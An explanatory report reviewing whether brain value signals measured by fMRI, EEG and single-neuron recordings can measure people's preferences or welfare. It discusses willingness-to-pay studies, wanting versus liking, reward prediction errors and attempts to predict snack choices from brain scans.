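# Can Neural Value Signals Measure True Preferences or Welfare?

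## What is a neural value signal, and what would it have to measure?

A neural value signal is brain activity that rises and falls with how much a person values an option or an outcome. Neuroscientists report such activity most often in two neighbouring regions at the front of the brain, the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC) and the orbitofrontal cortex (OFC). They also report it in the ventral striatum, a deep region whose activity follows expected reward. Some economists and neuroscientists have proposed using this activity to measure utility or welfare (how well a person's life goes for that person). Some AI researchers have proposed using it as evidence of what people want, which an AI system might learn from.

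Plassmann, O'Doherty and Rangel (2007), in *Orbitofrontal Cortex Encodes Willingness to Pay in Everyday Economic Transactions*, scanned hungry people's brains during trials in which they saw a picture of a familiar snack and bid real money for the right to eat it at the end of the session. Higher bids came with stronger activity in the medial OFC and in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, an area further up the side of the frontal lobe. Rangel and Clithero, in the textbook chapter *The Computation of Stimulus Values in Simple Choice*, call the same medial area vmPFC. Researchers use the two names loosely for overlapping tissue.

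The auction's rules make the bids informative. After the person bids, the experimenter draws a price at random. If the bid is at least as high as the price, the person gets the snack and pays the random price, not the bid. Otherwise the person gets no snack and pays nothing. Suppose a snack is worth $2 to someone. If she bids $1 and the price is $1.50, she misses a snack she would gladly have bought. If she bids $3 and the price is $2.50, she pays more than the snack is worth to her. A bid of exactly $2 avoids both mistakes. Newton-Fenner, Hewitt and colleagues (2023) point out in *Economic value in the Brain* that hypothetical questions about price draw inflated answers, but that honest bidding can stop being the best policy when the item for sale is a lottery ticket. For a snack, the bid is a reasonable estimate of subjective value, which is the worth of an option to a person as estimated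 from choices or bids.

### What the instruments record

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), the method used in the snack study, detects changes in blood oxygen, known as the BOLD ("blood-oxygenation-level-dependent") signal, rather than the firing of neurons. When neurons work harder they use more oxygen, but blood flow to the area rises by proportionally more, so the blood there ends up richer in oxygen. The response takes several seconds, and each voxel (the small cube of tissue that makes up one point of the image) holds a great many neurons. According to the review *Theoretical, Technical, and Analytical Foundations of Task-Based and Resting-State Functional Magnetic Resonance*, BOLD follows a region's input and local processing more closely than it follows the spikes, or electrical pulses, that the region's neurons send elsewhere.

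The link between BOLD and neural activity varies across the brain. Epp, Castrillón and colleagues (2025), in *BOLD signal changes can oppose oxygen metabolism across the human cortex*, measured oxygen use alongside BOLD in 40 people who did tasks such as mental arithmetic. In about 40% of the voxels where BOLD changed significantly, oxygen use moved in the opposite direction. During arithmetic, this mismatch occurred in 66% of the voxels where BOLD fell and 31% of those where it rose. The tasks did not involve valuation, and averaged over all the voxels where BOLD rose, oxygen use rose too. But mismatches were common in the default mode network, a set of regions that tend to become less active during demanding tasks and that includes much of the vmPFC. *Task-evoked deactivations* found a similar mismatch between BOLD and glucose use in the posterior cingulate cortex, another area where researchers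 have reported value signals. Glucose use rose there while BOLD stayed flat or fell.

Electroencephalography (EEG) records voltages on the scalp, each the summed activity of large groups of neurons firing together. EEG can separate events milliseconds apart but is poor at locating them, and the vmPFC is far from most of the scalp. Rangel and Clithero describe an EEG study in which activity proportional to subjective value appeared about 400 milliseconds into a decision. Reconstructing the source of that activity pointed to roughly the same vmPFC area as the fMRI work. They also cite evidence that people can choose the better option more often than chance in about 300 milliseconds, so at least some valuation must happen before that EEG signal.

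A fine electrode inside the brain can count the spikes of a single neuron. This takes surgery, so most such recordings come from animals, and the human ones come mostly from epilepsy patients whose doctors have implanted electrodes to locate their seizures. *Orbitofrontal cortex and the computation of economic value*, a 2007 review of these recordings, concluded that OFC neurons encode value itself rather than a by-product of seeing an item or preparing to reach for it. In *Irrational choices via a curvilinear representational geometry for value*, however, the firing of only 46 of 122 vmPFC neurons (38%) was related to the value of the offer. An fMRI voxel combines signals from neurons that track value and neurons that don't. *Electrophysiological population dynamics reveal context dependencies during decision making* used the snack auction with patients who had implanted electrodes, and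 activity in the OFC and other areas again rose with their bids.

### How researchers find a value signal

Whatever the instrument, the method begins with a number for the subjective value of each option to each person. Researchers can ask for a rating, run an auction, or work backwards from choices. Working backwards usually relies on a logistic model, in which the probability of choosing A over B is

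P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(V_A − V_B))),

where V_A and V_B are the subjective values and k says how consistently the person picks the better option. When the values are equal, the choice is a coin toss, and as the gap widens it approaches certainty. The analyst finds the values that best fit the choices the person made, then tests whether brain activity goes up and down with them from trial to trial. In the simplest version, activity = a + b × V + noise, and a value of b reliably above zero marks a candidate value signal.

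A neural signal that correlates with value is only a candidate value signal, because many other things also correlate with value. Rangel and Clithero note that neck and jaw muscle activity did so in a simple choice task, presumably because the muscles tensed with arousal or readiness to move. One way to separate value from arousal is to include foods that people dislike. Arousal is high for both loved and loathed foods and low for those in between, whereas value rises from loathed to loved. In a study that did this, vmPFC activity rose with value, activity in the insula and several other regions followed the U-shape of arousal, and the ventral striatum showed a mixture of the two.

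Reward prediction error, the difference between the reward received and the reward expected, is harder to separate from value. A picture of a favourite snack presents a valuable option, but it also produces a positive prediction error because the option is better than the average trial. Hare and colleagues separated the two in 2008 by showing a random cash prize or loss next to each food, which changed the prediction error without changing the value of the food. Activity in the vmPFC followed the value of the food, while activity in the ventral striatum followed the prediction error. Other studies do find value signals in the striatum, and Rangel and Clithero call the inconsistency puzzling. The snack study included control trials on which the experimenters told people what to bid. The pictures were just as appetising, but nobody had to work out a price, so activity that only reflected appetite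 should have appeared on those trials too.

The vmPFC result has held up across laboratories. Newton-Fenner and colleagues pooled 24 fMRI studies that used the same kind of auction, with 731 participants, and the vmPFC was the largest area where activity consistently rose with bids. Seventeen of the studies contributed to this result. They excluded studies that had examined only preselected regions, so the search was not limited to areas where researchers expected an effect. Individual samples were often small (19 people in the snack study), and pooling the locations of activity cannot show how precisely one person's bid could be read from a single scan.

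All of these studies test neural signals against behaviour, such as bids, ratings or choices. A signal that passes has been shown to track what people will pay for, pick or say they want, but this doesn't settle whether that is the quantity anyone should care about.

### Wanting, choosing and enjoying

Economists mostly work with revealed preference, which is preference inferred from choices alone. If the choices are consistent, economists can assign each option a number, called its decision utility, so that the chosen option has the higher number. In the eighteenth century, the philosopher Jeremy Bentham used "utility" to mean pleasure and pain. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997) revived his sense in *Back to Bentham?* under the name experienced utility, which is how good or bad an experience feels while it is happening.

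Suppose a smoker who wants to quit buys another pack on the way home. Her choice reveals a preference for the cigarettes over the money, so the cigarettes have higher decision utility for her. Their experienced utility may be slight, perhaps a few minutes' relief from craving. If asked, she says she would rather not smoke, and she may regard that as her true preference, meaning what she would prefer if free of error. (Whether people have true preferences in this sense is disputed.) If her vmPFC activity rose with her bid for the pack, the signal would accurately track her decision utility, but it would not show that she enjoys smoking or is better off with the pack.

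The gap also appears in ordinary patients. Kahneman and colleagues describe a trial of 682 people undergoing colonoscopy, in which doctors left the instrument in place about a minute longer for a randomly chosen half. The extra minute was uncomfortable, though for many patients less painful than what came before it. The patients who had it experienced more total discomfort but afterwards rated the whole procedure as less bad. In related experiments, people generally chose to repeat the episode they remembered more favourably, even when that meant avoidable discomfort. A brain signal calibrated to such choices would be calibrated to people's memory of an episode, which leaves out most of what they felt during it.

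Neuroscientists are well aware of the difference between choosing something and liking it. *The orbitofrontal cortex, food reward, body weight and obesity* notes that "subjective value" in economics refers to what a person chooses, not how pleasant they consciously find it. Newton-Fenner and colleagues suggest that the OFC may have more to do with liking, and the vmPFC with willingness to pay. That division is tentative, since in one comparison they also found an OFC site related to willingness to pay.

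### Finishing order and finishing times

A list of runners in the order they finished is an ordinal measure because it gives only their ranking. The list would be the same whether the winner led by a second or by ten minutes. Finishing times are cardinal because they also give the size of the differences.

A choice between two options shows only which one a person ranks higher. If someone picks tea over coffee and coffee over water, the numbers 3, 2 and 1 describe those choices, but so do 100, 2 and 1, or any other numbers in the same order. A cardinal scale also fixes the relative sizes of the differences. Its unit and zero point can change, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, but if the difference between tea and coffee is twice the difference between coffee and water, it must still be twice as large after the conversion.

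Brain measures are appealing partly because neural activity varies in degree, so it might show how much more a person values one thing than another, which a single choice cannot. But activity can rise with value without rising in proportion to it, so a researcher would have to show that equal differences in the signal correspond to equal differences in value. Comparing two people is even harder, because the researcher would also have to show that the same difference in signal corresponds to the same difference in value for both. Bids in dollars do not solve this problem, since a dollar matters more to a poor bidder than to a rich one.

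### Three theories of welfare

Which scale a measure needs, and of what, depends on what welfare is. Philosophers have three main theories.

According to hedonism, a life goes well to the extent that its pleasant experiences outweigh its unpleasant ones. On this view, a brain measure would have to track experienced utility from moment to moment. Adding up those moments would require a cardinal scale and a true zero, where an experience is neither good nor bad. Kahneman and colleagues argue that such a zero exists, by analogy with water that feels neither hot nor cold.

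According to preference satisfaction theories, a person's life goes well when they get what they want. Many versions count only what the person would want if well informed. A brain measure would need to show how strongly someone prefers one thing to another and, for the informed versions, to distinguish true preferences from the rest. Even then, it might not show whether those preferences are satisfied, because that can depend on facts outside the brain. If a woman wants her husband to be faithful, for example, a measure of her brain can't show whether he is.

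According to objective list theories, some things, such as friendship, knowledge, health and achievement, are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. A brain scan might detect traces of some of these, but most of the evidence would come from the person's circumstances. A neural value signal could at best serve as a proxy for the items that happen to correlate with it.

### Four tests for a brain measure

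To measure the smoker's preference or welfare, researchers have to say in advance whether they mean what she will buy, how smoking feels to her, or what she would want if she were free of error. They then have to check the signal against that target, not a convenient substitute.

A neural value signal's scale has to stay stable when the alternatives change, so that a reading of 5 means the same thing today as it did yesterday. Context normalization, the rescaling of the signal according to the other options present or recently encountered, is a known threat to this stability.

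A neural value signal also has to resist irrelevant influence. Bushong (2013) reports auctions in which people saw the same foods and trinkets as text, as pictures or as the real objects, and the form of display alone could raise bids by 40 to 61%. A signal that rose with those bids would pass the standard test of matching behaviour, but it would also include the effect of the display. That is a fault only if the display really is irrelevant, and it may not be, since a buyer who sees a real sandwich instead of the word "sandwich" learns something about how fresh it is.

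Finally, the measured quantity has to matter, and accuracy cannot establish that it does. A perfect measure of decision utility would matter a great deal under some preference theories and much less under hedonism. Kahneman and colleagues wanted economists to measure pleasure and pain, but they applied their analysis only where someone had already made a separate value judgement that experienced utility is a relevant standard for evaluating the outcomes.

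## Which brain signals have been proposed as measures of utility, and do they exist as described?

In 1881, more than forty years before anyone recorded an EEG from a human scalp, the economist Francis Ysidro Edgeworth imagined a machine that would register a person's pleasure continuously. An index on this "hedonimeter" would rise and fall with the person's feelings, and the machine would trace its height on a moving surface. The happiness in a stretch of time would be the area between the trace and the zero line. If u(t) is the height of the trace at time t, then

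happiness from a to b = ∫ u(t) dt, taken from t = a to t = b.

An hour at height 6 would count as much as three hours at height 2, and time below zero would subtract from the total.

Edgeworth measured pleasure in units of the smallest increase a person can notice. He took as an axiom that every such increase has the same value, whoever feels it, which allowed him to add up the happiness of a whole population. He admitted that we only infer other people's pleasures, but expected averaging over many people to make up for the lost accuracy. Averaging reduces random errors, but it doesn't help if one person's smallest noticeable increase is consistently larger than another's, a possibility the axiom rules out.

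According to *Edgeworth's exact and naturally weighted evolutionary utilitarianism* (2025), Edgeworth hoped to make an exact science of utilitarianism, the doctrine that we should maximize total pleasure. He modelled people as "quasi-Fechnerian" functions, named after Gustav Fechner, who helped found the experimental measurement of sensation, and gave each person their own capacity for pleasure. He therefore wanted his proposed machine to measure feeling and, because he equated a good life with a pleasant one, welfare as well. But he named no bodily process that such a machine could detect.

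### Kahneman's record of moments

Economists later gave up on measuring pleasure. Kahneman and colleagues identify two standard arguments for abandoning it. The first is that nobody can observe another person's feelings. The second is that nobody needs to, because rational people who want pleasure will choose whatever brings them the most of it. They challenge the second argument with an imaginary patient who has severe amnesia and owns two toasters, one that works normally and one that gives him an electric shock whenever he takes out the toast. He gasps and pulls his hand away, but by the next morning he has forgotten, so he doesn't mind which toaster he uses. The toasters therefore have the same decision utility for him but very different experienced utility.

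Kahneman and colleagues point out that when people rate the pleasantness of sugar solutions or the pain of electric shocks, their ratings change with the strength of the stimulus in much the same way from person to person. They also report on 53 colonoscopy patients who gave no ratings during the procedure, while an observer estimated each patient's discomfort every minute. The average of the worst estimate and the estimates near the end correlated at 0.71 with the patients' own later evaluations. Observers can evidently judge discomfort to some extent, although a correlation of that size leaves about half the variation between patients unexplained.

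This approach is based on instant utility, which is how good or bad an experience is at a given moment. Kahneman and colleagues would measure it through immediate reports or physiological signs. In *Objective happiness*, Kahneman (1999) came closer to proposing a brain signal, suggesting that the brain continuously evaluates the current state as good or bad and that this evaluation affects the body and behaviour. He defined a person's objective happiness over a period as their average instant utility during that period. Only the averaging rule is objective, since the readings still concern how the person feels.

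Kahneman and Riis, in *Living, and thinking about it*, list the conditions for calculating total experienced utility from reports of individual moments. The reports must correctly distinguish good moments from bad, rank moments by intensity, and be comparable between people. The order of the moments must not affect the total, and every moment must count equally. If these conditions hold, the average can usually rank two lives or two populations by total experienced utility, but a cardinal total requires further assumptions. Kahneman and Riis also reject Kahneman's earlier view that people's evaluations of their lives are merely flawed reports of how they felt. They count those evaluations as a separate part of well-being, so on their account even a perfect record of moments would not fully measure well-being.

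Kahneman and Riis thought the most promising physiological indicator of momentary feeling was the difference in EEG activity between the left and right sides of the prefrontal cortex, which the neuroscientist Richard Davidson and his team had studied for years. They hoped a portable version could follow people through the day. In the preface to a 1999 collection on the psychology of pleasure and pain, Kahneman, Diener and Schwarz had already predicted that real-time measures, including physiological ones, would eventually set the standard for accuracy.

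Kahneman and Riis describe the left-right difference in EEG activity as a measure of both the balance of good and bad feelings and the tendency to approach or avoid things. These usually go together, but anger is unpleasant and still drives people towards its target. Eddie Harmon-Jones and his colleagues found that anger goes with relatively greater activity on the left, the side that was supposed to indicate good feeling. The signal therefore seems to follow approach more closely than pleasure, which makes it a poor measure of how good people feel.

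### Three proposals from neuroeconomics

Camerer, Loewenstein and Prelec (2005), in *Neuroeconomics*, made a broader case for bringing neuroscience into economics. Economists had built their theories assuming that the brain would remain a black box, and they relied on choices because they could not measure feelings directly. The three argued that neuroscience was beginning to make such measurement possible. Economists could use the findings to add variables to their existing models or, more radically, ask what economics would look like if neuroscience had informed it from the start. They described behaviour as the product of interacting systems, some deliberate and some automatic, with both kinds involving emotion as well as reasoning.

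Their proposal is mainly about explaining choice, and it doesn't pick out one brain signal as utility. But it matters for welfare because economists usually assume that people are better off when they get what they want. That assumption is only safe if people tend to like what they want, which needs to be checked if separate brain systems produce wanting and liking.

Jamison (2008), in *Well-being and neuroeconomics*, proposed that neural data, together with surveys and other evidence besides choices, could improve assessments of well-being. He thought it slightly bizarre that modern economic theory concerns itself only with choices. He also regarded true utility as ultimately subjective, so he did not claim that a scan could settle how well off someone is. His is the most cautious of the proposals and the hardest to refute, because it requires only that neural data, even if noisy and incomplete,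 add something that surveys and choices miss.

In his 2010 book *Foundations of Neuroeconomic Analysis*, the neuroscientist Paul Glimcher argued that the brain actually calculates utility, whereas many economists say only that people choose as if they did. The economist Milton Friedman compared people making choices to a skilled billiards player, who shoots as if he had worked out the geometry but hasn't. In Glimcher's theory, an option's "subjective value", which this report calls a neural value signal, is the average firing rate of certain groups of neurons, measured in spikes per second. The option with the higher rate is usually chosen, though the process is partly random. *The utility of goods or actions?* (Petracca, 2022) notes that most neuroeconomists agree that the brain computes utility in some form. It also reports the philosopher Roberto Fumagalli's objection that a neural notion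 of utility adds a new ambiguity without clarifying the older notions.

Glimcher's quantity concerns choice. It would be cardinal, but so is any firing rate, whatever it represents. The claim that equal differences in spikes per second represent equal differences in worth needs separate evidence.

### A common currency

Someone deciding whether to spend $3 on a sandwich has to weigh food against money. According to the common-currency hypothesis, the brain does this by converting both to a single scale and comparing them. Kahneman and Riis appeal to the same idea when they argue that people could not resolve conflicts between approach and avoidance unless the brain could combine the values of different experiences. They cite the physiologist Michel Cabanac, who proposed that the currency is pleasure. Most neuroeconomists instead define it through choice, so evidence for a common currency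 is not by itself evidence that the currency is pleasure.

The human evidence comes largely from fMRI studies in which different kinds of reward activate overlapping brain areas. In 2009 Vikram Chib and colleagues scanned people making choices about money, snacks and non-food goods, and found one area of the vmPFC where activity rose with the value of all three. A 2013 analysis by Oscar Bartra, Joseph McGuire and Joseph Kable pooled 206 fMRI studies and found that activity in both the vmPFC and the ventral striatum rose with the subjective value of money and of other rewards such as food.

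Overlap alone is weak evidence for a single scale, because one voxel can contain separate groups of neurons for food and for money. Even if the same neurons responded to both, $3 might produce twice as strong a response as a sandwich that the person values at $3. In 2011 Dino Levy and Glimcher tested for a common scale by asking hungry, thirsty people to choose between gambles for money, food and water. Activity in the vmPFC and the striatum followed the value of both money and food, but only vmPFC activity did so on a common scale that could support choices between them. Activity in the hypothalamus mainly followed the value of food, while activity in the posterior cingulate cortex mainly followed the value of money.

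In 2013, Daniel McNamee and colleagues looked at patterns of activity across many voxels. In one part of the medial prefrontal cortex, they found a pattern for value that did not depend on the kind of good. Further down, in the medial OFC, they found separate patterns for food and for consumer goods. So the evidence supports a common scale in a fairly small area, surrounded by tissue where the patterns for value depend on the kind of good. An average over the whole region would mix the two types of pattern.

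### Hayden and Niv's objection

Hayden and Niv, in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex* (2021), doubt that a common currency plays much part in ordinary choice. They define value as a single number that an option has regardless of the alternatives, in units that apply to every kind of good. They accept that the brain can compute such numbers when it has to, but deny that it does so by default.

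They give the example of a choice between an orange and a car. A very thirsty person takes the orange, a person who needs to travel takes the car, and neither has to put a value on both. Harder choices may not require values either. Someone hunting for an apartment could combine price, size, area and amenities into a score for each apartment, but she could also pick the cheapest, or compare the apartments feature by feature and take the one that wins most often. When researchers let people decide what information to uncover, they tend to compare all the options on one feature before moving to the next feature, whereas someone calculating a total for each option would look at all the features of one option first. Some of these shortcuts produce stable preferences that run in a circle, with A over B, B over C and C over A. No set of numbers can represent those preferences, because A would need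 a higher number than itself.

If people often choose this way, researchers still have to explain why brain activity follows value so reliably. Hayden and Niv answer that experimenters estimate value from choices, so anything that influences choice will correlate with those estimates. They compare the brain to a swarm of bees looking for a new hive. Possible sites differ in about 20 features that matter to the bees, but each scout checks only three or four of these features, and does so badly. Scouts that find a good enough site advertise it, growing support attracts more support, and the swarm usually ends up somewhere suitable. The scouts' signals would correlate with the value of the sites, although no bee had calculated that value.

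They also point to results that fit poorly with a pure value signal. When researchers present two options one after the other, activity in value-related areas follows the value of the first option, but the response to the second follows the difference in value between the two, which suggests that comparison has already begun. Most OFC neurons show no relation to value, and some fire less as value rises. When an experiment uses only a few options, neurons that merely identify each option could look like value neurons by chance. For example, if a neuron fires most for grape juice, and grape juice happens to be the favourite, its firing will correlate with value.

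Nobody has a measure of value that is independent of behaviour, a further difficulty that Hayden and Niv call "the neuroeconomic relativity problem". If some neurons followed a person's choices perfectly, a researcher would need cases where value and preference differ to show that the neurons represented value, and identifying those cases requires an independent measure of value. Value neurons may still exist, but correlation with choice can't distinguish them from preference neurons. The distinction hardly matters for predicting what people will buy, but it matters a great deal to anyone who hopes to use brain signals as a check on choices, because a signal that matched every choice would also match the mistaken ones.

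### Choosing without values

Hayden and Niv's alternative comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that studies how a system can learn by trial and error to obtain reward. Some of its methods learn what to do without learning what each option is worth. In an actor-critic model, a "critic" estimates how much reward to expect from a situation as a whole. An "actor" becomes more likely to repeat an action that leads to more reward than the critic estimated, and less likely to repeat one that leads to less.

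Suppose four actions produce 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. The actor might settle on always taking the third action, with weights of 0, 0, 1 and 0. This behaviour is optimal because no action produces more juice. The fourth action is worth as much as the third, but it has the same weight as the first. If brain activity reflected these weights, someone measuring it could tell which action the animal would take, but not how good any of the actions was.

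Hayden and Niv cite an experiment by Stefano Palminteri and colleagues in support. People learned which of two options won money more often and, separately, which of two other options lost money less often. When then offered the worse winning option or the better losing one, they tended to take the losing one. This is hard to explain if they had learned values, because an option that sometimes wins is worth more than one that sometimes loses. They may instead have learned a policy, since the losing option was the one they had got used to choosing. But context normalization could also produce this result. If the brain rescales values within each pair, the better losing option gets a high score and the worse winning option a low one. Hayden and Niv accept that valuation models with this kind of rescaling can explain similar effects of context.

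### What the OFC recordings show

The best evidence on the other side comes from single neurons in monkeys. In 2006 Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad recorded from the OFC while monkeys chose between different amounts of different juices. As Petracca describes, they found three types of neuron. The activity of "offer value" neurons varied with the value of the offered amount of one juice. "Chosen value" neurons varied with the value of the option the monkey chose, regardless of juice type. "Chosen juice" neurons indicated which juice the monkey chose, regardless of the amount.

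The common-currency hypothesis predicts chosen value neurons. Suppose a monkey is indifferent between one drop of grape juice and three drops of apple juice. A neuron that fires 15 times a second when the monkey takes the grape juice should fire at about the same rate when the monkey takes the apple juice. A neuron that only identified the juice would not do this. In later work, Padoa-Schioppa and Assad reported that responses to one juice stayed the same when the other juice on offer changed, as they should if each option has a value of its own. Other laboratories have found responses that do depend on the alternatives. Damage to the OFC also disrupts choice severely, much more than damage to areas that control movement does.

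Hayden and Niv propose a stricter test, which relies on amounts of a real currency adding up. Researchers would teach a monkey that two pictures each promise 0.1 ml of juice and a third promises 0.2 ml, then show the first two together for the first time. If the neurons responded to the pair as they do to the third picture, it would be hard to argue that they were merely responding to familiar items. As of 2021, Hayden and Niv knew of no one who had done this. They also suggest changing which option an animal prefers without changing what the option is worth, for instance through mere exposure, and checking that the neural response stays the same. Existing evidence suggests it may not, because activity in the OFC changes when training shifts people's preferences in ways that should not affect economic value.

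The monkey recordings make it hard to argue that the brain never represents value on a common scale. But they come from trained animals choosing repeatedly between two juices, which is just the kind of situation where calculating a value for each option might help. They provide little evidence about how often people do this when choosing an apartment or a career, so they don't refute Hayden and Niv's claim that the brain doesn't do it by default.

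### Goods or actions

Researchers who agree that the brain computes value have disagreed about whether it assigns that value to goods or to actions. A monkey that looks left to get juice could be choosing the juice or the eye movement. In 1999 Michael Platt and Glimcher found that activity in a part of the parietal cortex that helps control eye movements varied with the size and probability of the reward for looking in a particular direction. They described the monkeys as choosing between actions. The OFC neurons that Padoa-Schioppa and Assad recorded responded to the juice regardless of where it appeared or what movement it required, which suggested a choice between goods.

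To measure utility, researchers need to know whether a signal encodes the value of a good or the value of the action needed to get it. A man on the sofa might love an orange but not feel like walking to the kitchen for it. A researcher who recorded the low value of fetching the orange could wrongly conclude that he dislikes oranges. If the researcher recorded the high value of the orange instead, they could wrongly predict that he will get up.

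Petracca reports that the goods view is widely thought to be winning, and that Glimcher accepts the gist of it but suspects that a decision may begin with goods and end with actions. Several problems remain. Some studies find traces of location and movement in OFC activity. When the effort needed to get a reward varies, neurons in the anterior cingulate cortex, another frontal area, seem to combine effort with the other components of value. When Padoa-Schioppa and a colleague varied effort by changing how far monkeys had to move their eyes, the monkeys still appeared to choose between goods. But the experimenters acknowledged that outside the laboratory, a choice often cannot be separated from the action that carries it out. Petracca gives the example of a diner who picks up two bottles of wine, reads the labels and perhaps asks for a taste before deciding, so that his actions help determine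 what each bottle is worth to him.

Petracca also lists decisions for which the OFC does not seem necessary, including habitual choices and easy choices between a large and a small reward. Decisions based on moral values rather than desirability may not involve OFC value signals either. If so, measuring OFC signals would miss some of the preferences that people care about most. Researchers also cannot apply the monkey findings directly to human scans, because the human results centre on the vmPFC, which belongs to a different network from the OFC and has few direct connections with it. The vmPFC also has few connections with motor areas, so it is unlikely to receive the information needed to calculate the cost of an action.

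### Wanting without liking

Hayden and Niv acknowledge that economic value covers only the "wanting" side of value, not "liking". The neuroscientist Kent Berridge developed this distinction with Terry Robinson and others through experiments on rats. Wanting is the pull that a reward or a reminder of it exerts on behaviour, and liking is the pleasure of having it.

Rats cannot rate their pleasure, so Berridge measured their facial reactions to taste. A rat that tastes sugar licks its lips and sticks out its tongue rhythmically, and a rat that tastes something bitter gapes and shakes its head. Human babies react in similar ways. Many researchers once considered dopamine, a chemical messenger, to be the brain's pleasure signal. If dopamine produced the enjoyment of food, removing it should stop the lip-licking. Berridge and his colleagues used a toxin to destroy nearly all the dopamine in parts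 of the rats' brains. The rats stopped eating and would have starved without artificial feeding. But they still licked their lips as much as normal rats did when the experimenters put sugar solution directly into their mouths.

Cindy Wyvell and Berridge raised dopamine instead. They trained rats to press a lever for sugar and, separately, to associate a cue with sugar. They then injected amphetamine, which increases dopamine, into the nucleus accumbens, part of the ventral striatum. When the cue appeared, these rats pressed the lever far more than rats without the drug, even though no sugar was available. When they tasted sugar, their faces showed no extra pleasure.

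An animal can even want something it has never liked. In 2013, Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge taught rats that when a lever appeared, they would get a squirt of disgustingly salty water, and the rats learned to keep away from the lever. The experimenters then gave the rats drugs that made them crave salt. The next time the lever appeared, the rats rushed to it and nibbled it, although they had not yet tasted the salt in their new state and so could not have learned that it would now be pleasant.

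If Edgeworth's machine measured dopamine, it would show no pleasure in the first group of rats as they licked their lips, and extra pleasure in the rats on amphetamine when they were only working harder. This is a problem for any reading that relies on the ventral striatum. Berridge's group did find small "hotspots" where opioid drugs make rats like sugar more, but the one in the rat nucleus accumbens takes up only about a cubic millimetre, next to tissue where the same drugs increase wanting alone. An fMRI signal from the whole region would combine activity from both areas.

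The separation between wanting and liking may be less clear in humans. In 2019 Laura Ferreri and colleagues played music to people who had taken a drug that increases dopamine, a drug that blocks its effects, or a placebo. People enjoyed the music more on the first drug and less on the second. Dopamine may therefore contribute to some human pleasures, perhaps those that depend on anticipation, but that would not make wanting a substitute for liking.

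### Better than expected

Dopamine neurons are also the best-known source of another signal that is easy to mistake for utility, the reward prediction error, which is the reward received minus the reward expected. Wolfram Schultz and colleagues found this pattern in the 1990s when they recorded from these neurons while monkeys received juice. An unexpected drop of juice produced a burst of firing. Once the monkeys had learned that a light came before the juice, the neurons fired at the light and no longer responded to the juice. If the juice then failed to arrive, their firing dipped below its normal level.

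Two trials show why it is not a level of value. On Monday a woman expects to win $2 in a game and wins $5. On Tuesday she expects $12 and wins $10.

| | Expected | Received | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | $2 | $5 | +$3 |
| Tuesday | $12 | $10 | −$2 |

She would much rather have Tuesday's $10, but the prediction error is higher on Monday. A researcher who used the error to measure value would rank the two outcomes in the wrong order, so the signal fails even as an ordinal measure. Adding the expected reward back to the error would recover the right amounts, but the researcher would need to know that expected reward in the same units. When the outcome isn't money, this is the kind of quantity the brain reading was supposed to provide.

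Summing prediction errors over a lifetime would give an even worse measure of welfare. Someone whose days were reliably pleasant would come to expect them, so her prediction errors would stay close to zero. Her total could be lower than that of someone who lived in misery with occasional small improvements.

Prediction errors may still be related to how people feel. Robb Rutledge and colleagues (2014) repeatedly asked people how happy they were while they gambled for small sums. Their answers depended less on how much they had won overall than on whether recent results had been better than expected. If that holds outside the laboratory, a record of prediction errors might help track short-term changes in mood, but it would be a poor guide to how much a person valued what she had received.

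## How well do brain readings recover what people would choose?

Economists sometimes need to know what people would choose when they can't observe the choice. A government deciding whether to protect a coastline, for example, can't look up what people pay for it, and people tend to overstate in surveys what they would pay. If the brain evaluates things even when there is nothing to decide, a scan might help predict what people would choose. Smith, Bernheim and colleagues (2013), in *Neural Activity Reveals Preferences Without Choices*, tested this idea with snacks so they could check the predictions against real choices.

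Thirty-five hungry people lay in a brain scanner and looked at pictures of 100 snacks, three times each. The data from eight of them were discarded because they moved their heads too much. Participants knew they would have to eat some of one snack at the end, which gave them a reason to pay attention, but they didn't know they would get to choose between snacks. After leaving the scanner, they made real choices between pairs of the snacks, then rated how much they liked each one from −3 to 3.

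For each person, the scans produced readings from about 45,000 voxels. Smith and colleagues calculated how much each voxel's response differed between the two snacks in a pair, and put these differences into a logistic model:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(c + w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + ...))),

where d₁ is the first voxel's response to snack A minus its response to snack B, w₁ is the weight that the model gives to that voxel, and c is a constant. With thousands of weights and only 48 choices to learn from, such a model can fit every choice perfectly and still be useless for predicting new ones. The researchers therefore used a method called LASSO, which picks the weights that maximize

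(average log-likelihood of the choices) − λ(|w₁| + |w₂| + ...).

The log-likelihood measures how well the model fits the choices, and the second term penalizes large weights. The penalty pushes most weights to exactly zero, which removes those voxels from the model, and a larger λ removes more of them. On average, about 21 voxels remained. The researchers held back two pairs of snacks at a time, fitted the model to the other 48 pairs, and predicted the choices for the two held-back pairs.

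### A result too good to be true

Each snack appeared in only one pair, so the model was never trained on snacks from the choices it later had to predict. Smith and colleagues adopted this rule after a problem with an earlier design. The first ten people had chosen between 200 random pairs that reused the same snacks, and the model predicted their choices with well over 80% accuracy.

The researchers realized that the model could predict choices without measuring value. Among 45,000 voxels, one may respond strongly only to crisps, another only to nuts and another only to raisins. If a participant picks crisps over nuts and nuts over raisins, the model can give the crisps voxel a high weight and the raisins voxel a low one. It will then correctly predict that the participant will pick crisps over raisins, but only because it has identified the snacks and ranked them from earlier choices. The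 researchers therefore changed the design for the remaining 17 people and left the first ten out of the analysis of individual choices.

### Accuracy for new snacks and new people

The table shows how well the corrected method worked. Guessing would be right half the time in every row.

| Prediction | Correct |
|---|---|
| One person's choice between two new snacks, from their scan | 61.3% |
| Whether a group rates a new snack above the median, from the same group's scans | 73% |
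| Whether a group rates a new snack above the median, from a model fitted to other people | 60.3% |
| One person's choice between two snacks, from their own ratings | 85–90% |

The model's accuracy averaged 61.3%, but ranged from 44% to 76% across the 17 people. It did significantly better than chance for nine of them, and was right 68% of the time for that group. That figure is probably slightly too high, because the researchers selected the nine by how well the model had predicted their choices. For these nine, when the model's predicted probability rose by 10 percentage points, the share of correct predictions rose by about 8. For the other eight, the probabilities had no relation to what they chose. The researchers checked whether these eight had paid less attention, had weaker preferences or had moved more in the scanner, and found no sign of any of these, so nobody could tell in advance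 whose scans would be informative.

Predictions for groups were better because averaging over 27 people removes some of the noise. To see whether a model would work for new people, the researchers fitted it to 14 of the 27 and tested it on the other 13, repeating this with 200 random splits. The model was right 60.3% of the time, although its average confidence was about 80%. This overconfidence could make errors easy to miss where nobody can check the predictions.

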